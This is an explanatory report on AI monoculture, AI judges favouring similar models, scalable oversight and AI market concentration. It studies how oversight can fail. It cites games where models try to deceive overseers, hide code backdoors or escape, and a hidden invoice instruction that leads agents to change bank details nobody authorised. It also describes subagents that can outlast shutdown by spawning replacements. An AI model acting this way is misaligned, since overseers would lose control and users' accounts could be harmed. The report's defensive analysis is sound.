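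This result assumes that the shared algorithm is only about as good as each separate one. A shared algorithm could instead be an ensemble, which combines the assessments of many algorithms into one. In the paper's hiring simulations, the ensemble chose the best candidates, separate algorithms did almost as well, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst.

That defence has a practical weakness, because someone has to keep all the different algorithms running. An ensemble centralises the decision without consolidating the systems behind it, so it loses its advantage if the market consolidates to a single system. Hedden and Raghavan themselves doubt whether such ensembles are feasible. Combining models also gains little when they make the same mistakes, as the measurements of language models suggest they do.

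They also expect competition to limit the harm, because a firm can profit by finding good candidates whom the shared algorithm overlooks. They cite a theorem guaranteeing that firms choosing freely will achieve at least half of the best possible collective result. They call the remaining harm modest and expect it to be well below the limit in most cases, but the theorem allows a loss as large as half of the best possible result.

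### Variety and knowledge collapse

Similarity between models may do more damage over time if they learn from one another's outputs. To test this, Hodel and West split a fixed amount of text among up to 16 small models and repeatedly retrained them on their pooled outputs. After each round, they measured how well the models predicted genuine text.

More variety did not always help. The single model did best at first, because it had all the text, but its predictions soon got much worse. The 16 models started badly, each with a sixteenth of the text, and then improved. Over all ten rounds, using four models gave the best average result. In a run of 20 rounds, the best number of models was more than four.

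The advantage of variety grew when Hodel and West used larger models and more text. Replacing 10% of the generated text with genuine text in every round slowed the deterioration but did not remove the advantage. But their largest models had only about 350 million parameters. They also created variety by giving each model different text, whereas commercial developers train on much of the same material, so four companies with similar training data might not get the benefit of the four-model ecosystem. Hodel and West scored the models separately and averaged the results, so they did not test how well the models could work together.

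### Sameness by default and by choice

AI systems may behave alike by default or because they are rewarded for it. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) separates the two with a simple game. Two players each answer an open question, such as naming a city or a letter of the alphabet, without communicating. In one version any valid answer earns the reward, in another the answers have to match, and in a third they have to differ.

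When any answer would do, each of the 16 language models gave the same answer as an independent copy of itself more often than people matched one another. Ballestero and colleagues call this primary monoculture. The models also changed their behaviour when the reward changed, which is strategic monoculture.

| Reward | Two copies of the same model give the same answer | Two people give the same answer |
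|---|---|---|
| For matching | 72% | 31% |
| For differing | 27% | 3.5% |

The models were therefore better than people at matching each other's choices and worse at making different ones. Their written reasoning often included the right strategy of choosing something obscure, but two copies tended to choose the same obscure thing. Picking at random would have worked much better, since two players who each pick a random letter of the alphabet agree only 3.8% of the time.

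Pairing different models reduced agreement in every version of the game, as did raising the temperature, the setting that makes a model's output more random. Both changes made it easier for models to differ but harder for them to match. Telling a model to list many answers and pick one at random also helped it differ. None of these changes closed the gap between models and people. Agents that need to avoid one another, for instance by choosing different delivery routes, may therefore need a rule or a coordinator to separate them. Their similarity, rather than any difference in ability, would then be a reason to centralise.

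Markets can sometimes lead similar AI systems to make different choices. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulates a freight market in which language models choose carriers. On the first day, their choices were extremely similar. Whether they stayed similar depended on the market's institutions, because prices, capacities and ratings changed in response to what the agents did. Experiments that hold these fixed can show only how alike agents are at the start.

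### Diverse groups and discovery

*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) argues that major discoveries are more likely to come from diverse groups of AI agents than from one superintelligent agent. A diverse group considers more hypotheses, pursues unpopular ones for longer, and lets cautious members work alongside speculative ones.

One example is the peptic ulcer. For decades, most researchers blamed stomach acid, and an influential study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria. A few researchers kept working on the bacterial explanation, which turned out to be correct. If everyone had weighed the early evidence the same way, they might all have abandoned that explanation. Combining methods helped in the case of DNA, since Watson and Crick's model of the double helix relied on Rosalind Franklin's X-ray data.

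A theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page gives conditions under which a diverse group can outperform a group of the best individuals on a hard problem. The best individuals tend to think alike and get stuck in the same place, while someone with a different method can carry on from there. The theorem assumes that wherever one problem-solver gets stuck, another can make progress. Models that share blind spots may not meet this condition, even if there are many of them.

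Singer and Garzino Demo say that nothing in these mechanisms is specific to people. That may be right, but their evidence comes from human history and abstract models. Famous discoveries are also a biased sample, because few people remember the unpopular hypotheses that were wrong. A large developer could train several different agents itself, which would provide varied ideas but would leave everyone dependent on one company.

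AI systems whose outputs look alike do not necessarily produce the same ideas. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) studied code that programmers submitted to Kaggle contests. They increasingly seeded their random number generators with 42, a long-standing programmers' joke that language models seem to have reinforced. This makes the code more uniform without making the solutions less varied. Burtch argues that research on homogenisation rarely distinguishes shared wording from shared ideas.

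### Variety as insurance

Hodel and West mention two disasters that monoculture made worse. In Ireland in the 1840s, dependence on a single crop helped potato blight cause a famine. Before the financial crisis of 2007–2008, large, closely linked banks were behaving in similar ways. The banks were separate companies, so counting them would have overstated how varied they were.

Using different AI models makes it less likely that they all fail at once, but does not by itself reduce average downtime. If ten hospitals each use a model with a 1% chance per year of a fault that disables it for a day, their combined downtime averages a tenth of a day per year, whether they use one model or ten. With one shared model, there is a 1% chance each year that all ten hospitals lose it at once. With ten models that fail independently, there is almost a 10% chance that at least one fails, but practically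 no chance that all of them do.

Variety therefore makes small failures more common and a total failure much rarer. This is worthwhile if the harm grows faster than the number of failures. For example, if one hospital's model fails, the other nine hospitals can take its patients, but not if their models fail too.

A shared failure may also be harder to notice. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* points out that when similar systems fail in the same way, the result looks like agreement.

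Hedden and Raghavan warn against relying on a quick analogy with crops. The hospital example shows that the analogy holds only if faults are independent and the other systems have spare capacity. Variety also costs money, because each model needs its own testing, updates and trained staff. If ten models each get a tenth of the attention that one would get, each may fail more often.

### Where a single better system still wins

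The opening calculation gives a rough test of whether to replace several models with a single better one. If three models each have a 10% error rate and err independently, the single model needs an error rate below 2.8% to beat their majority vote. If the three share a source of error half the time, it only needs a rate below 6.4%. Replacing the models is therefore easier to justify the more alike they are.

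In several of the measurements, a single model beat a group of models. On Colombian law, the best model was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 84.3% for a vote of 15 models. Kohli's best model matched or beat the panel on every dataset. On one of Hossain and colleagues' two main datasets, the three strongest models did better without the weaker ones, although they state in their introduction that mixing frontier and open-weight models gave the highest majority accuracy.

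In a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, firms hired the best people when each used the latest model from a different AI company. These models were more alike than a random selection, but their accuracy more than made up for it. Among the arrangements that used language models, firms did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model. Greater accuracy can therefore justify some loss of variety, even when complete uniformity is not the best choice.

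The best model for a task is easier to identify after testing than before. In Kohli's study, Qwen3-32B came first on one dataset and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another. A company that had standardised on Qwen3-32B after the first result would not have had the best model for the second task.

Variety is also worth more when someone can check the answers. On 98.4% of the questions about Colombian law, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a vote could not show which one. A programmer who can reliably test each model's code needs only one correct program rather than a majority.

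A hospital could use the best model for daily work and keep a different one ready for when it fails. The backup might not need to be a frontier model, because a weaker model makes more mistakes but is less likely to make the same ones. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of frontier models had an average correlation of 0.42 with those of frontier models from other companies, but only 0.07 with those of small open-weight models.

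## Human oversight when AI systems check other AI systems

AI systems produce more work than people can check, so people increasingly have other AI systems check it. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) calls this practice "AI oversight". People still have to decide whether to trust the checker. That decision is easier in some ways and harder in others when one system does most of the checking.

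### One system to inspect, or several

Suppose a regulator has 100 days a year to inspect the AI systems that approve payments at ten banks. If each bank has its own system, the regulator can spend ten days on each. If all ten use the same one, it can spend all 100 days on that system, and correcting a fault once fixes it at every bank. In an emergency, the regulator may need to contact only one operator.

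Companies that run all of their own agents have a similar advantage because, as Reid and colleagues point out, a single organisation can impose controls on every agent it governs. When agents from several organisations work together, each organisation can control only its own agents, and its logs and monitoring usually don't cover the others.

If all banks use the same AI system, the regulator has nothing to compare it with. If ten banks used different systems and one approved a payment that the other nine would reject, the regulator would know where to look. The regulator may also need AI to make sense of a system's records. If no other AI can do this, the regulator has to rely on the system it is inspecting.

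### Measuring how alike two models are

A second system is a useful check only if it makes different mistakes. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so their rate of agreement says little about this. Goel and colleagues therefore developed a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), which subtracts the agreement expected from two unrelated models of the same accuracy:

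CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models answer questions with four options, and each gives the right option a probability of 70% on average. If they were unrelated, both would choose the right option 49% of the time and the same wrong option 3% of the time, so the expected agreement is 52%. If the observed agreement is 64%, CAPA is (0.64 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.25. Unrelated models score 0, and the maximum is 1.

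CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, which some earlier measures did not. It also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so it can detect similarities that do not show in the models' first choices.

### Judges that favour similar models

Goel and colleagues then had nine open-weight models judge 39 models' written answers to 8,707 exam questions. The judges marked each answer right or wrong without an answer key. Each model also took a multiple-choice version of the test, which gave its true accuracy and its similarity to each judge.

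Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice test, at 51% against 41%. Across all models, the average correlation between similarity and score was 0.84. Part of this correlation arose because accurate models resemble accurate judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

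This could happen even if judges had no preference for related models, because a judge without an answer key accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. Suppose a judge would get 80 of 100 questions right and accepts only answers that match its own. One model gets 70 right, all on questions the judge also gets right, and makes the same mistake as the judge on another 15, so the judge gives it a score of 85. A second model gets 75 right, but the judge is wrong on 15 of these. If the second model never makes the same mistake as the judge, it scores 60, and the judge ranks it below the first model even though it got more questions right.

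Similarity also matters when one model trains another. In a second experiment, small models labelled training data for larger ones on 15 tasks. The larger models became more accurate by 7.4 percentage points on average, and they gained more on tasks where the two models had made different mistakes. Both experiments show only correlations. To establish a cause, researchers would need a way to make a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable.

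### What later studies found

A judge that prefers answers from its own model family may be right that they are better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by comparing different judges' verdicts on the same answers. The study used four families of open-weight models, and no model judged its own output. Counting ties as half, the Yi judge preferred Yi's answers 49.7% of the time, while the other judges preferred them 42.1% of the time. The Yi judge therefore favoured its own family by 7.6 percentage points, even though it chose that family's answers only about half the time.

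All four families had a bias of this kind, ranging from 3.4 to 8.4 points, and it did not shrink when Awuni and colleagues controlled for human judgements of quality. Familiarity may explain part of the bias, because judges could predict text from their own family more easily, and allowing for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. These were older models and often unreliable judges, since swapping the order of two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of comparisons.

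Newer models can also favour their own answers. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of scientific work by AI agents, used GPT-5.6 Sol as both a contestant and a judge. It reports that Sol overrated itself relative to the other judges by about twice the gap between first and second place. Sol also ranked Luna, another OpenAI model, second of nine, while both other judges ranked Luna fourth. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge of medical answers favoured its own answers, ranking them on average 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did.

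The bias is not universal. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), GPT-4o mini favoured its own responses but not those of an older GPT-4 model, and Llama 3.3 70B slightly disfavoured its own. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) found that a Claude judge rated Claude models 0.34 points above others, but judges from OpenAI and Google also rated Claude models higher, by 0.39 and 0.35 points. The Claude judge therefore showed no extra preference for Claude models. This comparison would not detect a preference that all three judges shared.

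An AI judge's scoring tendencies are hard to correct for because they can change with the task. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on one benchmark and among the harshest on another.

A model may also be too lenient in checking work because it has just done that work itself. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate actions that appeared earlier in the conversation as the model's own output, and rate the same actions when a user presented them in a new conversation. Models often rated an action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own output. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction hidden in its source material.

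Telling the model that it had written the code was not enough to cause this bias. The bias was strongest when the model had actually just produced the action, so a test that uses stored examples can make a monitor look more reliable than it is. Starting a new conversation for each check is an easy way to avoid much of this problem, but the model still has the same blind spots.

### Overseeing a more capable system

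Similarity is only one problem for an overseer, because the system it checks may also be more capable. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with games in which one model tries to deceive or escape and another tries to stop it. They gave each model ratings on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If the overseer's rating in a game is *O* and its opponent's is *S*, the overseer's chance of winning is

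1 / (1 + 10^((S − O)/400))

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins half the time, while one rated 400 points lower wins 9% of the time.

A model's skill at a game generally rises with its general capability, which Engels and colleagues measured using Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on people's preferences between models. In their theory, a game can have a minimum capability below which a model can't play at all and a maximum above which it stops improving. For example, two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, however intelligent they are otherwise.

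| Game | Overseer's task | Who gains more from general capability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap in general capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a harmful function hidden in a program | Attacker | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | Overseer | 9.4% |

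The figure for Debate is barely better than chance, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. The figure for Backdoor Code may be too pessimistic, because it comes from lines fitted to the results. In the actual games, even the strongest attackers did not do much better than 50% against the weakest overseers. More capable attackers won more often because more of their backdoors worked, not because they were better at hiding a working backdoor.

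These are simple games, and the models deceived only because they were instructed to, so the percentages provide little evidence about the chance of controlling a real system. They do show that a capability gap matters more for some kinds of checking than for others.

### Whether a chain of overseers helps

If a trusted system is too weak to oversee the strongest one, it might oversee a slightly stronger system, which then oversees the next, and so on. Smaller gaps in capability make each step easier, but every step has to succeed. The table applies the formula from Engels and colleagues to an invented case in which the strongest system is 800 points more capable than the first overseer. Each column assumes that an overseer has a different advantage over an attacker of equal general capability.

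| Steps | No advantage | 400-point advantage | 800-point advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 25% | 83% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 33% | 88% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 27% | 87% |

A chain of overseers helps only if checking is easier than deceiving. Without that advantage, extra steps only add chances to fail. Even with it, extra steps eventually stop helping, in this case somewhere between four and eight steps. Making the work easier to check improves oversight more than adding overseers does. With a single overseer, raising the advantage from 400 to 800 points increases the chance of success from 9% to 50%, which is higher than any chain achieves at 400 points.

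A chain of overseers also needs intermediate models. If one system is far ahead and nobody maintains the others, the gap may be too large for a single step, with no models in between to bridge it. A rival of equal capability would be much better placed to oversee the leading system, and with the 400-point advantage it would succeed 91% of the time in one step. But the first overseer in the chain has to be trustworthy, and coming from another company does not by itself make a rival's model trustworthy.

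The intermediate models could all come from one developer that keeps its older versions running. However, models close in capability, especially those from the same family, may share mistakes and judge one another leniently, which would lower the chance that oversight succeeds at each step. Engels and colleagues treat the steps as independent, but acknowledge that dependencies between them could lessen or worsen errors.

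People can oversee a model better with AI help, even if the helper is imperfect. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) found that people who could consult an unreliable chatbot did substantially better on the test tasks than either the chatbot alone or people without help. This is encouraging, but an assistant that is trying to deceive people is a greater challenge than an unreliable one.

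AI judges also can't fully replace answers that people have checked. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction for the judge's bias can reduce the amount of verified data needed by more than half. If evaluating a model reliably takes 1,000 verified answers without an AI judge, it would still take at least 500 with such a judge. This limit applies to every judge available for evaluating the strongest model.

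### Who authorised the action

Overseers also need to know who asked for an action. Suppose a manager asks an assistant agent to summarise unpaid invoices, and one invoice contains a hidden instruction to change a supplier's bank details. The assistant lacks permission to do this, so it asks a finance agent that has it. The finance agent treats the request as legitimate and makes a change that nobody authorised.

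Reid and colleagues call this a confused deputy failure and note that it can occur in many kinds of process. Language models are particularly prone to it because their developers generally don't train them to question the authority of whoever sends an instruction. In some systems, an agent can also get around its own limits by starting another agent with the permissions it lacks.

After something goes wrong, it can be difficult to find out who was responsible. The record may be incomplete, or so long that nobody can identify the decisive step. In other cases there is no decisive step, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. Better records help with the first two problems. For the third, Reid and colleagues suggest naming the people accountable for a system in advance.

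An orchestrator can help by keeping one record of all the work it assigns. But if its subagents use its credentials, the record may attribute all their actions to the orchestrator. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how information also gets lost when the orchestrator delegates work. The orchestrator summarises the user's request and gives a subagent part of it, and the subagent uses a credential that identifies the software but not the user.

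*AI Identity* (2026) warns that an agent three steps down a chain can cause harm that nobody can trace to a responsible person. It cites a survey by the software company Gravitee in which only 24.4% of organisations reported full visibility into communication between their agents.

### Stopping an activity spread over many instances

If an engineer shuts down an orchestrator agent, the subagents it started may keep working without supervision. Reid and colleagues recommend recursive shutdown, in which an orchestrator tells its subagents to stop when it stops. As a backup, they suggest a time limit for each agent and caps on how many can run at once.

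Time limits and shutdown orders have to cover agents that start other agents. If every subagent expires after an hour but can start a replacement that gets a new hour, the activity can continue indefinitely although no single agent breaks the limit. To prevent this, the replacement would have to inherit the original deadline. Recursive shutdown, in which each agent passes the order to the agents it started, can also fail, because the order may not get through if an agent in the middle has crashed.

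Centralisation can make it easier to stop an activity that AI agents are carrying out. If all the agents run on a model that one company hosts, the company can cut them off together, though it might also cut off hospitals and banks that use the same model for something else. The developer of an open-weight model cannot cut off agents that run on other people's copies of it.

When agents belong to different organisations, each organisation can stop only its own agents and may be unable to undo what they have already done. Reid and colleagues note that reversing a data transfer or binding purchase requires the other party's cooperation or a legal process, both of which are much slower than the agents.

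People can hand over work to an AI system without losing control of it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that they may still be able to make the important decisions, replace the system and revise the arrangement. To keep control of a central system, its operators need both the authority to switch it off and a workable substitute.

### Which remedies researchers have tested

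Using evaluators from different model families makes their errors less correlated, but the benefit is limited. In *SynthAVE* (2026), the errors of AI judges had an average correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. At those levels, even an unlimited number of judges from one family would be equivalent to only about 1.9 independent judges, and an unlimited number from different families to about 2.9. The study's 21 judge configurations were together equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, though the panel still did better than any single configuration.

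Kohli's panel had no clear advantage over its best member, and more sophisticated ways of combining votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. Gradient Institute therefore recommends treating unanimity on an unfamiliar or ambiguous case as a possible warning sign. It also recommends human review and rule-based checks, which may fail in different ways from language models.

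The choice of judges still matters. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the mix of model families on a panel altered 18.5% of outcomes compared with a balanced panel. *K-Bench* suggests excluding competing models from the panel or adding enough neutral judges to outvote them.

Records of delegation are at an earlier stage. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* finds that several proposals would record the whole chain and narrow agents' permissions at every step. It describes their agreement as a design intuition shared by a few early sources. *AI Identity* likewise reports that the main techniques are not yet in production use. Under one proposal, *AgentCap* (2026), each agent signs the permission it passes on, and the software checks every signature in the chain before allowing an action. In the invoice example, the assistant could pass on permission to read invoices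 but not to change bank details. Under *Agent-ZTA* (2026), a security problem at one point in the chain could also restrict the other agents before anyone withdraws their credentials.

Reid and colleagues recommend that human reviewers be able to stop an agent, withdraw its access to tools and undo its actions, but they report no tests of these measures. They also warn that reviewers who face too many requests start approving them automatically and can eventually lose the skills they need to judge the work.

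A company can test its reviewers by planting known errors. If the reviewers catch 45 of 50 errors when they have plenty of time but only 20 at their normal workload, the company needs more reviewers or slower agents. Reid and colleagues also suggest reserving some decisions for people, so that reviewers stay in practice.

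## Market data on how concentrated deployed AI is

A company can use a rival's model as a checker or a backup only if rivals exist and their models are good enough. Market data help to show whether such rivals exist, but the answer depends on what is measured. A different model becomes the most capable every few weeks, yet a few developers receive most of what businesses spend on models. Neither fact shows how many of the models in use derive from the same base model.

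### How often the lead changes

OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI, the research organisation that compiles the index. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026. The median model led for about seven weeks.

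This is hard to reconcile with the compounding lead that some growth models predict, because leads should then have become longer over time. But the count tracks AI models rather than companies, so it exaggerates the turnover among companies. For example, it includes OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, at 150.5 points, overtaking OpenAI's own GPT-5, at 150.0, in October 2025.

Some of the changes are also too small to trust. Scores published by Epoch AI in May 2026 put Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, by 156.6 to 155.9. A later set reverses the order, with Gemini at 155.1 and GPT-5.3 Codex still at 155.9. The later set puts GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 at 161.0, each with an uncertainty range of more than 10 points.

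Close scores are therefore better evidence of competition than the number of changes. In the later set, OpenAI and Anthropic are practically level, and the best listed models from Google and Meta are six or seven points behind. However, the index mainly covers models that outsiders can use. If a developer kept a much stronger model for its own research, the scores would not show its lead.

### How far behind open-weight models are

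Open-weight models limit what a leading developer can demand, because customers can switch to a model that nobody can withdraw. How much this protects them depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the leading ones. Updates in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average lag at around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The four-month lag corresponds to 8 points on the index, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

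The lag is longer for some skills. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the level the best closed models had reached 6–7 months earlier. On a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, the lag was about seven months. Single releases can also be further behind than the average. GLM-5.2 scored 152.7 on the general index in June 2026, a level that Gemini 3 Pro had passed seven months before.

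Public benchmarks may overstate how well open-weight models perform. *How far behind are open models?* compares public and private benchmarks and finds that the public ones underestimate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. If that correction applied to Epoch AI's general index, the four-month lag would become nearly eight months. The analysis also mentions a possible bias in the other direction, because testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, which may not serve them at full quality.

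Open-weight models' lag of several months matters less to customers whose tasks those models can already do. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding and agent tasks that took Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. The newsletter Interconnects AI describes a repeating pattern in which closed models make new and more valuable tasks possible, and open-weight models later make them much cheaper. A leading company can keep earning a great deal in such a market as long as its models take on new valuable tasks before the earlier ones become cheap.

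### What businesses spend

In late 2025, three developers accounted for an estimated 88% of businesses' use of language models through an API, the interface by which software sends requests to a hosted model. *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), a report by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, put Anthropic's share at 40%, OpenAI's at 27% and Google's at 21%.

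Menlo asked about 500 decision-makers at US companies what share of their AI workloads ran on each model. It weighted the answers by the scale of each business and compared the results with published financial figures. The shares therefore estimate spending from reported use. Menlo also has a stake in the result, because it has invested in Anthropic in several funding rounds, according to TechBriefly's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in enterprise AI market* (2025).

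Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which has invested in OpenAI, instead found OpenAI in the lead when it polled 100 chief information officers at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast* reports that OpenAI received about 56% of these companies' spending on models. The officers expected OpenAI's share to fall to 53% in 2026, with Anthropic and Google at 18% each. Each investor's survey ranked a company it had invested in first. The samples may explain some of the difference in results, because a16z polled only large companies, while Menlo's estimate also includes applications built by startups.

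Ramp, which processes payments for mostly American businesses, has data on actual transactions. In April 2026, 34.4% of the companies in its index paid Anthropic and 32.3% paid OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time*. These percentages are not market shares, because a company counts once for each supplier it pays, however much it spends. By August, Ramp's data showed OpenAI recovering, as Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*.

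The ranking of vendors is different again for software that orchestrates agents. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, describes a VentureBeat survey from August in which 162 companies named their main platform. OpenAI's came first, Google's second and Anthropic's a distant third. Among companies that had OpenAI's platform, 69% made it their main one, compared with 38% of those that had Anthropic's. A developer can therefore sell a lot of model use without supplying the software that directs the agents.

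The latest estimate is in Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), published in November. The table compares it with the others.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business API spending, late 2025 (Tully and colleagues) | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| Large companies' model spending, forecast for 2026 (a16z) | 18% | 53% | 18% |
| Companies paying each developer, April 2026 (The Decoder) | 34.4% | 32.3% | – |
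| Main agent platform, August 2026 (Marshall) | 11% | 33% | 24% |
| Business API spending, November 2026 (Menlo Ventures) | 55% | 31% | 9% |

The two investors disagree about who leads, but both sets of figures put the market well past the point at which US merger guidelines call it highly concentrated. Based on the Herfindahl index, Menlo's shares give an effective number of about 3.5 developers for 2025 and just under 2.5 for 2026, while a16z's forecast gives just under 3.

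The same data show that customers can change suppliers quickly. By Menlo's estimates, OpenAI's share fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, and Google's fell from 21% to 9% in the following year. In a16z's survey, the share of companies using three or more model families rose from 68% to 81% in less than a year. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, thinks customers' usual reluctance to change suppliers won't protect the leaders because AI is developing too fast.

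Spending also understates the role of open-weight models. Menlo puts them at 4% of business spending but 19% of use, up from 11% a year earlier. If both percentages describe the same market, the average unit of use costs nearly six times as much on a closed model. A price rise by the leading developers would push more customers towards open-weight models.

Menlo reports that AI agents account for 80% of tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models. People may still choose the models for these agents, but changing one widely used agent's default model could move a lot of traffic at once. OpenRouter is only one channel, and its users can switch models more easily than most.

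### Shared ancestry

Companies that want to adapt a strong open-weight model have few to choose from. In Epoch AI's scores from June 2026, the top open-weight models include Z.ai's GLM-5.2, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which all come from Chinese developers and score within about three points of one another. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scores nine points below the lowest of the three. The number of adapted models could therefore keep growing while more of them are built on the same few base models.

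Ancestry is harder to trace among closed models because customers cannot inspect their parameters. Similar behaviour can suggest that two models are related, as with the Google and Writer models that made almost identical mistakes, but only the developers can confirm it.

### Why spending concentrates while the lead moves

Training a model costs the same however many customers the developer has. If a model costs $3 billion to train, a developer that sells 300 billion answers has to recover one cent from each, while one that sells 30 billion has to recover ten cents. The larger developer can charge less or spend more on its next model. The think tank Bruegel warned that exponentially growing training costs were becoming a barrier to entry that neither limits on large technology companies nor public investment would remove.

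Menlo's figures suggest that this cost is still large compared with sales. Each dollar spent on developing models in 2026 brought in $1.70 of revenue, so development spending equalled about 59% of revenue. A developer with a tenth of the leader's sales would need outside money to spend as much on training as the leader.

A developer whose agents do more work can also collect more records of what succeeds, especially in fields such as coding, where software can check the results. This is the feedback between use and quality in RAND's model. The feedback is weaker if rivals can learn from the leader's outputs or if customers keep their records private.

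Model developers can sell finished products as well as models. Menlo estimates that spending on coding tools reached $34 billion in 2026. Of this, $24 billion went to coding agents made by model developers, up from $1 billion a year earlier. These agents' share of spending on coding tools rose from less than a quarter to about 70%. *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) reports that two companies share 70% of the market and that one is far ahead. Its total matches Menlo's, so it probably uses the same data and is not separate confirmation.

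The other toolmakers' combined revenue almost tripled to $10 billion, but their share fell because the market as a whole grew faster. Many of them buy their models from the companies they compete with, so whether this counts as healthy competition depends on whether they can still get good models on fair terms.

Imitation works against all of these advantages, partly because followers do not have to pay for experiments that the leader has already shown to be useless. Money therefore concentrates among the few companies that can afford frontier training, but an expensive model from one of them may lead for only a few weeks.

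### Disputes over distillation

Distillation is the most contested form of imitation because the follower learns directly from a product the leader sells. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using large numbers of fraudulent accounts to distil its Claude models.

Such accusations are hard for outsiders to judge because the developer making them holds the account records, and two models can behave alike because they trained on similar public text. Even proof that a company collected another model's outputs would not show how much those outputs improved the company's own model. The length of the open-weight lag does not show this either, since it reflects every kind of copying and the followers' own research.

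If leading developers managed to prevent distillation, the lag would probably grow, but nobody knows by how much. Customers would have fewer close substitutes, so they could become more dependent on the leaders, who could charge more for longer. Models would also be more diverse, because fewer would inherit the same teacher's mistakes.

A leading AI company may have a commercial interest in overstating the problem, but it has a real grievance if rivals break its terms of use. It pays for the research, and investors have less reason to fund the next model if rivals can copy the result within weeks.

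### OpenAI's decision on Cursor

The coding tool Cursor lets users choose among models from several developers. Tully and colleagues partly credit this choice for Cursor's success against GitHub Copilot, which came first and had Microsoft's backing. Cursor's users could try a new model such as Claude Sonnet 3.5 as soon as it appeared, while the models available in Copilot depended on Microsoft's partnerships.

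In 2026, SpaceX, whose Grok models compete with OpenAI's, bought Cursor, an OpenAI customer. On 28 August, OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models because of the acquisition, and proposed 12 November as the cut-off date.

OpenAI could withdraw its models from Cursor, a popular product, with about eleven weeks' notice. Its power was limited because Cursor already worked with other developers' models, so users had substitutes as long as those developers kept supplying it. The maker of a tool built only on OpenAI's models would have had to rebuild it in that time.

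A tool that offers many models may not stay neutral. If each leading developer buys a popular tool and its rivals withdraw their models from it, customers will have to choose a tool and a model together. Switching could then become much harder, even if the number of models stayed the same.

### Personal agents as gateways

Personal agents, which shop, book and send messages for a user, could make customers far more dependent on one supplier than models do. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly power, warns in its November 2026 report *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* that a few companies could come to control the agents through which people use most other services.

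OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all released personal agents since the middle of 2026. *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) lists 29 Google products that Google's assistant can draw on and 18 Microsoft products that Microsoft's assistant can draw on. Some of these products direct users to the company's own assistant, some share data with it or connect to it in ways closed to rivals, and some do both.

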